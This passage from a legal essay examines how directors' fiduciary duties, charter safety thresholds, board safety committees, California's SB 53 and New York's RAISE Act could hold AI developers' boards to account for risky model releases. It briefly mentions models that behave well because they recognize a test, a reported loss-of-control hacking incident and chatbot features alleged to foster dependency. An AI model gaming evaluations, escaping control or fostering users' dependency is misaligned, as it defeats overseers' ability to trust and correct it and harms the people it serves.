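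If the board releases the model now and someone sues to hold the directors responsible, the suit's chances depend on the five parts of the duty.

| Duty | Owed to | What directors owe | Court review | Who may sue | Who can remove directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | The corporation and its shareholders | Long-term value for shareholders | Light, unless directors have a conflict or are selling the company | Shareholders | Shareholders |
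| Team production | The corporation, meaning everyone invested in it | Keeping the team together | Light, with no rule for dividing gains | Shareholders | Shareholders, though the theory needs their votes to be weak |
| Constituency statute | The corporation | Nothing extra; directors may consider other groups | Light | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| PBC balancing duty | The corporation and its shareholders | Weighing profit, the people affected and a public benefit | Light | Shareholders with a minimum stake | Shareholders, or a body such as Anthropic's trust |
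| Duty to humanity | Everyone | Unsettled | Unknown | Nobody, except where charity law lets an official act | Whoever the charter names |
| Mission-only rule on safety | A purpose | Ignoring shareholders' financial interests | Probably a check on motives | Shareholders; attorneys general, through OpenAI's Foundation | The Foundation; other shareholders within limits |

Under shareholder primacy, the plaintiff would have to prove a conflict of interest, bad faith or, if the charter has no waiver, gross negligence. She would struggle to attack the decision itself, which was the better one for shareholders. Under team production, she would have to show that directors took something for themselves, because the theory has no other standard for judging whether they treated the team badly. A constituency statute wouldn't help her.

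A shareholder of a public benefit corporation would have to prove that no person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve the release. Counting strangers' losses at a tenth of their value may be callous, but a court probably wouldn't call it irrational, and the directors never have to state the weight they used. Someone suing on behalf of humanity would first have to persuade a court to hear the case.

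A mission-only rule is the easiest of these duties to enforce, because the plaintiff would have to prove what the directors considered, not the right weight for strangers' losses or the true chance of a disaster. A board paper recommending release because of the extra $3 billion for shareholders would be strong evidence of a breach, even if the model never hurt anyone. Enforcement would still be hard, because directors can describe revenue as money for the mission. At OpenAI, most of the people who could act on a breach are the directors who would have committed it.

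### Writing safety thresholds into the charter

A company could put a precise rule in its charter so that a court would not have to examine the directors' motives. The rule might forbid the company from releasing a model that can attack a hospital's computers without human help until the company has finished certain tests and an outside evaluator has confirmed that the safeguards work. A plaintiff would then have to prove only that the company released a model with this ability before finishing the tests.

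Directors who knowingly broke a rule requiring tests before a release would probably be acting in bad faith, so a charter waiver wouldn't protect them. A judge could also order them to delay the release until the tests were done. That order would be much easier to supervise than one requiring the climate strategy ClientEarth wanted from Shell.

Developers currently keep most rules of this kind in policies outside their charters. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments and release plans are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The board and the trust must both approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger other companies' systems already pose. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal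 group recommends safeguards and the chief executive or a substitute decides whether a model is safe enough, although the nonprofit's safety committee can halt it.

The case for leaving thresholds out of the charter is that they go out of date. OpenAI's framework had no safeguards for the most dangerous class of model when the company concluded that it might have built one, and a charter takes even longer to change than a policy. A charter could require the company to follow whatever thresholds an independent committee sets, but how well that rule worked would depend on the committee.

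Developers also seem unwilling to bind themselves this tightly. In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before New York's City Council. None would promise to automatically block the release of a model that failed independent safety tests (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). They had some reason to refuse, since a badly designed test could hold up a harmless model.

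Sharma suggests a more flexible rule. A company would specify who can pause a release, what evidence triggers the pause and who may override it. Anyone who overrode it would have to record the reasons before the release. Sharma also wants the finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. This would help because a board may be legally free to wait but unable to afford it, which no duty can solve.

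### A safety committee on every board

Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, made up of three independent directors who are experts in the field. The committee would review a compliance framework, recommend it to the full board and require regular audits. The proposal is based on the audit committees that oversee listed companies' accounts. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies it.

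Expert directors are harder to mislead. Strine illustrates the risk of lacking them with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron claimed to have protected itself against certain losses through separate entities that it had funded almost entirely with its own stock. If the stock fell, the protection would disappear just when Enron needed it. Strine thinks the directors would have seen this if they had asked someone to explain how the arrangement worked. A director who understands AI models is more likely to ask, for example, whether a model behaved well in a test because it had recognized the test.

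A machine learning expert chairs OpenAI's committee, while neither member of Anthropic's comes from AI research. Fan and Nguyen suggest that a venture capital trade association could publish a list of experts willing to serve. That may be convenient, but the association represents investors, and committee members are supposed to be able to resist investors.

The proposal does not change the directors' duty. Fan and Nguyen say the committee would make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders." In the hypothetical decision, a committee that estimated every risk perfectly and served only the company's shareholders should still recommend releasing now. To change the result, the committee would need both a different duty and the power to stop a release.

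Having a committee would also help directors defeat an oversight claim, but the committee would receive warnings that directors could be liable for ignoring. Experts on the committee would find it especially hard to claim that they hadn't understood those warnings.

### Judging how the board decided

Gadinis thinks courts should examine how a company makes its safety decisions. In a May 2026 Fortune article, he proposed three requirements. Companies would set safety policies through a documented process, with expert advice, named decision-makers and stated reasons. Senior officers would be accountable for what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold. Companies would also audit their own compliance and report to a board committee with enough independence and expertise to act.

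Gadinis thinks judges could review directors' decisions about AI safety the way they already review a sale of the company or the dismissal of a chief executive, by examining how carefully the directors approached the decision. He calls this a "social business judgment standard" and wants it partly because he expects Congress to act too slowly.

Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, also identifies the main weakness of existing law: a company's legal form gives directors discretion but doesn't specify how they should use it, and the oversight duty requires them to pay attention but not to reach any particular conclusion. His own standard has much the same limit. A board could still meet it if it heard from experts, wrote down its reasons, counted outsiders' losses at 10 cents on the dollar and released the model.

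But the board would have had to write down the weight it used, and few directors would want a judge, a journalist or a customer to read that they had valued strangers' losses at a tenth of their shareholders'. They might raise the weight, or keep it and lower their estimate of the risk. To detect a lowered estimate, a court would need the risk estimates that others gave the board at the time.

Gadinis also argues that verdicts against a company can make the oversight duty stricter. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. These amounts are tiny for such companies, but Gadinis contends that once a jury has found a design unreasonably dangerous, directors can no longer treat the danger as an ordinary business risk. This would help shareholders overcome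 the problem in the SolarWinds case, where the company had broken no cybersecurity law. It wouldn't help the first victims of a new kind of accident, because no verdict would exist yet.

### Letting more people sue

A company or legislature could also let more people enforce the directors' duties. Employees could do so because they know the most about what happens inside a developer, and a public official could represent people who have never dealt with the developer.

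Anthropic's trust agreement shows how narrow such rights can be. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can enforce the trust only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. At Anthropic's size, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the trust, so most of those who could sue help to run Anthropic or the trust.

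Wider standing to sue achieves little if the duty is vague. If any citizen could enforce the balancing duty, she would still have to prove that no sensible person would have released the model. Wider standing would be much more useful if the charter required named tests, because she could prove that the company had not completed them. A rival could abuse this right by paying for a lawsuit to delay a competitor's launch. A charter could reduce that risk by allowing outsiders to seek only an order to finish the tests, not damages.

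People injured by a model can already sue the company, and Petrin (2026) points out that harm to outsiders can lead to direct and derivative claims against directors and officers. But those lawsuits come after the harm, and a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $20 trillion of damage.

### Laws that directors may not knowingly break

Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly break the law for profit. Strine applied this rule to the Massey mine. A safety statute can therefore bind directors under every duty in the table, even if they serve only shareholders.

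California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use and how they review safeguards before releasing a model. The law also requires these developers to "comply with" their own frameworks (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). A developer that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

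Suppose the company in the invented example had promised in its framework to finish the extra tests before release. Breaking that promise would be worth $2.2 billion to shareholders and might bring a penalty of only $1 million, but Delaware's rule forbids directors to break the law because the gain exceeds the penalty. A shareholder would have to prove that the framework required the tests, that the company released the model without them and that the directors knew both facts. She would not have to prove anything about weights or probabilities. No Delaware court seems to have ruled on a breach of a company's own framework, but the California law treats such a breach as a violation, so her argument would be strong.

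The weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. SB 53 requires them to describe their approach to testing but doesn't require any particular test. A developer can also change its promises, and has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. This seems to let it drop a promise, release the model and explain itself a few weeks later.

SB 53 covers only some dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The $6 trillion that investors would lose in the hypothetical disaster doesn't count, because it is lost share value. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't reach OpenAI's hacking incident. The reason seems to be the law's definitions, under which a developer must report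 a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or harm on the catastrophic scale. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that an earlier version of SB 53 was stronger, but legislators dropped safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Large developers must register with the state, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million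 for later ones.

New York has also set up more government bodies to enforce its law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services opened registration in November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that legislators should begin by holding developers to their own commitments because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

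Companies can't avoid these laws by reincorporating. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it can apply to a Texas corporation like SpaceX. Congress could override the state laws, however, and SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. 張 reports that Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems as of November 4, 2026. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker ones, directors would lose the legal obligations that now make their companies' promises binding.

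The European Union's AI Act may affect boards less directly. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, note that the Act doesn't regulate boards but creates expectations that companies will assess risks in advance and keep records. They argue that this weakens the case for judges to defer to directors. A judge who can read a risk assessment written before the decision has less need to rely on hindsight to work out what the danger was.

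### What evaluators' reports could prove

The hardest thing to prove in most of these claims is what the directors knew. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, could make this much easier. Suppose an evaluator tells the board that releasing the model now carries a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, and the directors approve the release using their own figure of 0.01 percent. They would have to explain why they rejected the evaluator's figure, even though it doesn't prove them wrong. A judge might doubt their good faith if their only explanation was the launch date.

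An evaluator's report can show what the directors knew only if it reaches them. Blue Bell's managers had the listeria results for years while its board heard almost nothing. A charter or contract could require evaluators to send their findings to every director, and the minutes could record the board's discussion. Because Delaware limited shareholders' access to company records in 2025, a report in the formal board papers would be far more useful to them than a warning in a private email.

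SB 53 already requires some of this evidence. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years. Employees who assess the most serious risks must have an anonymous way to report dangers, and the company must share their reports with its directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

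These quarterly reports could matter in a case like *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over ChatGPT features that allegedly fostered psychological dependency. According to Gadinis, the complaint alleges that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor. If staff had reported this to directors who then did nothing, a shareholder could argue that the directors had ignored a warning. The allegation alone doesn't show that the board knew.

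Evaluators' reports can also protect careless directors. A board that relies in good faith on a favorable report from a qualified expert has a good defense, which gives the company a reason to hire lenient evaluators or limit what they test. A report is better evidence if the company can't choose the evaluator on its own or stop the evaluator from publishing. Courts would also have to be careful not to give too much weight to a single alarming report among several reassuring ones, or boards might commission fewer tests to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

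### Whether company law is the wrong tool

Many scholars, including Tallarita, think that directors' duties, however precise, are a poor way to prevent AI disasters, as the title of Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) makes clear in his case. Legislators can bind every developer at once, and they have a better claim than any board to decide how much risk strangers should bear. A law that requires the extra tests in effect sets w for every developer.

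Competition strengthens this objection. Suppose the developer's delay might lead a careless rival to release a similar model that it would otherwise have abandoned, and that this release would have a 0.2 percent chance of causing an equally costly disaster. The rival's release would carry an expected loss of $42 billion. Waiting is otherwise better for everyone by $13.8 billion, so, ignoring the rival's profits, it stops being better if the delay has more than about a one-in-three chance of causing that release.

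Even if the rival will release its model anyway, waiting still removes some of the danger. The objection therefore depends on how one company's delay changes what others do. Directors can rarely know this effect, and they have a financial reason to exaggerate it. The objection is also weaker for tests that every developer must complete. Over time, though, a company that keeps waiting alone may lose the customers and researchers it needs to stay at the frontier, which would leave its careful directors in control of a less important company.

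Strine compares the problem to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to survive. He wants to rely mainly on regulation and thinks it needs to be international, because a dangerous AI system is dangerous everywhere, regardless of where its maker is incorporated. State laws can't reach a foreign developer that stays out of those states, and a charter rule binds only the company that adopts it.

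These are good reasons to rely mainly on regulation, but existing regulation still depends heavily on directors. A $1 million fine won't deter a company that can gain billions by breaking its promise, but personal liability might deter the directors who vote to break it. Directors also oversee the frameworks that the state laws enforce. A board that serves only shareholders has a reason to keep its company's framework vague, because precise promises make violations easier to prove. Under a mission-only rule, directors couldn't cite the cost to shareholders as a reason to omit a test.
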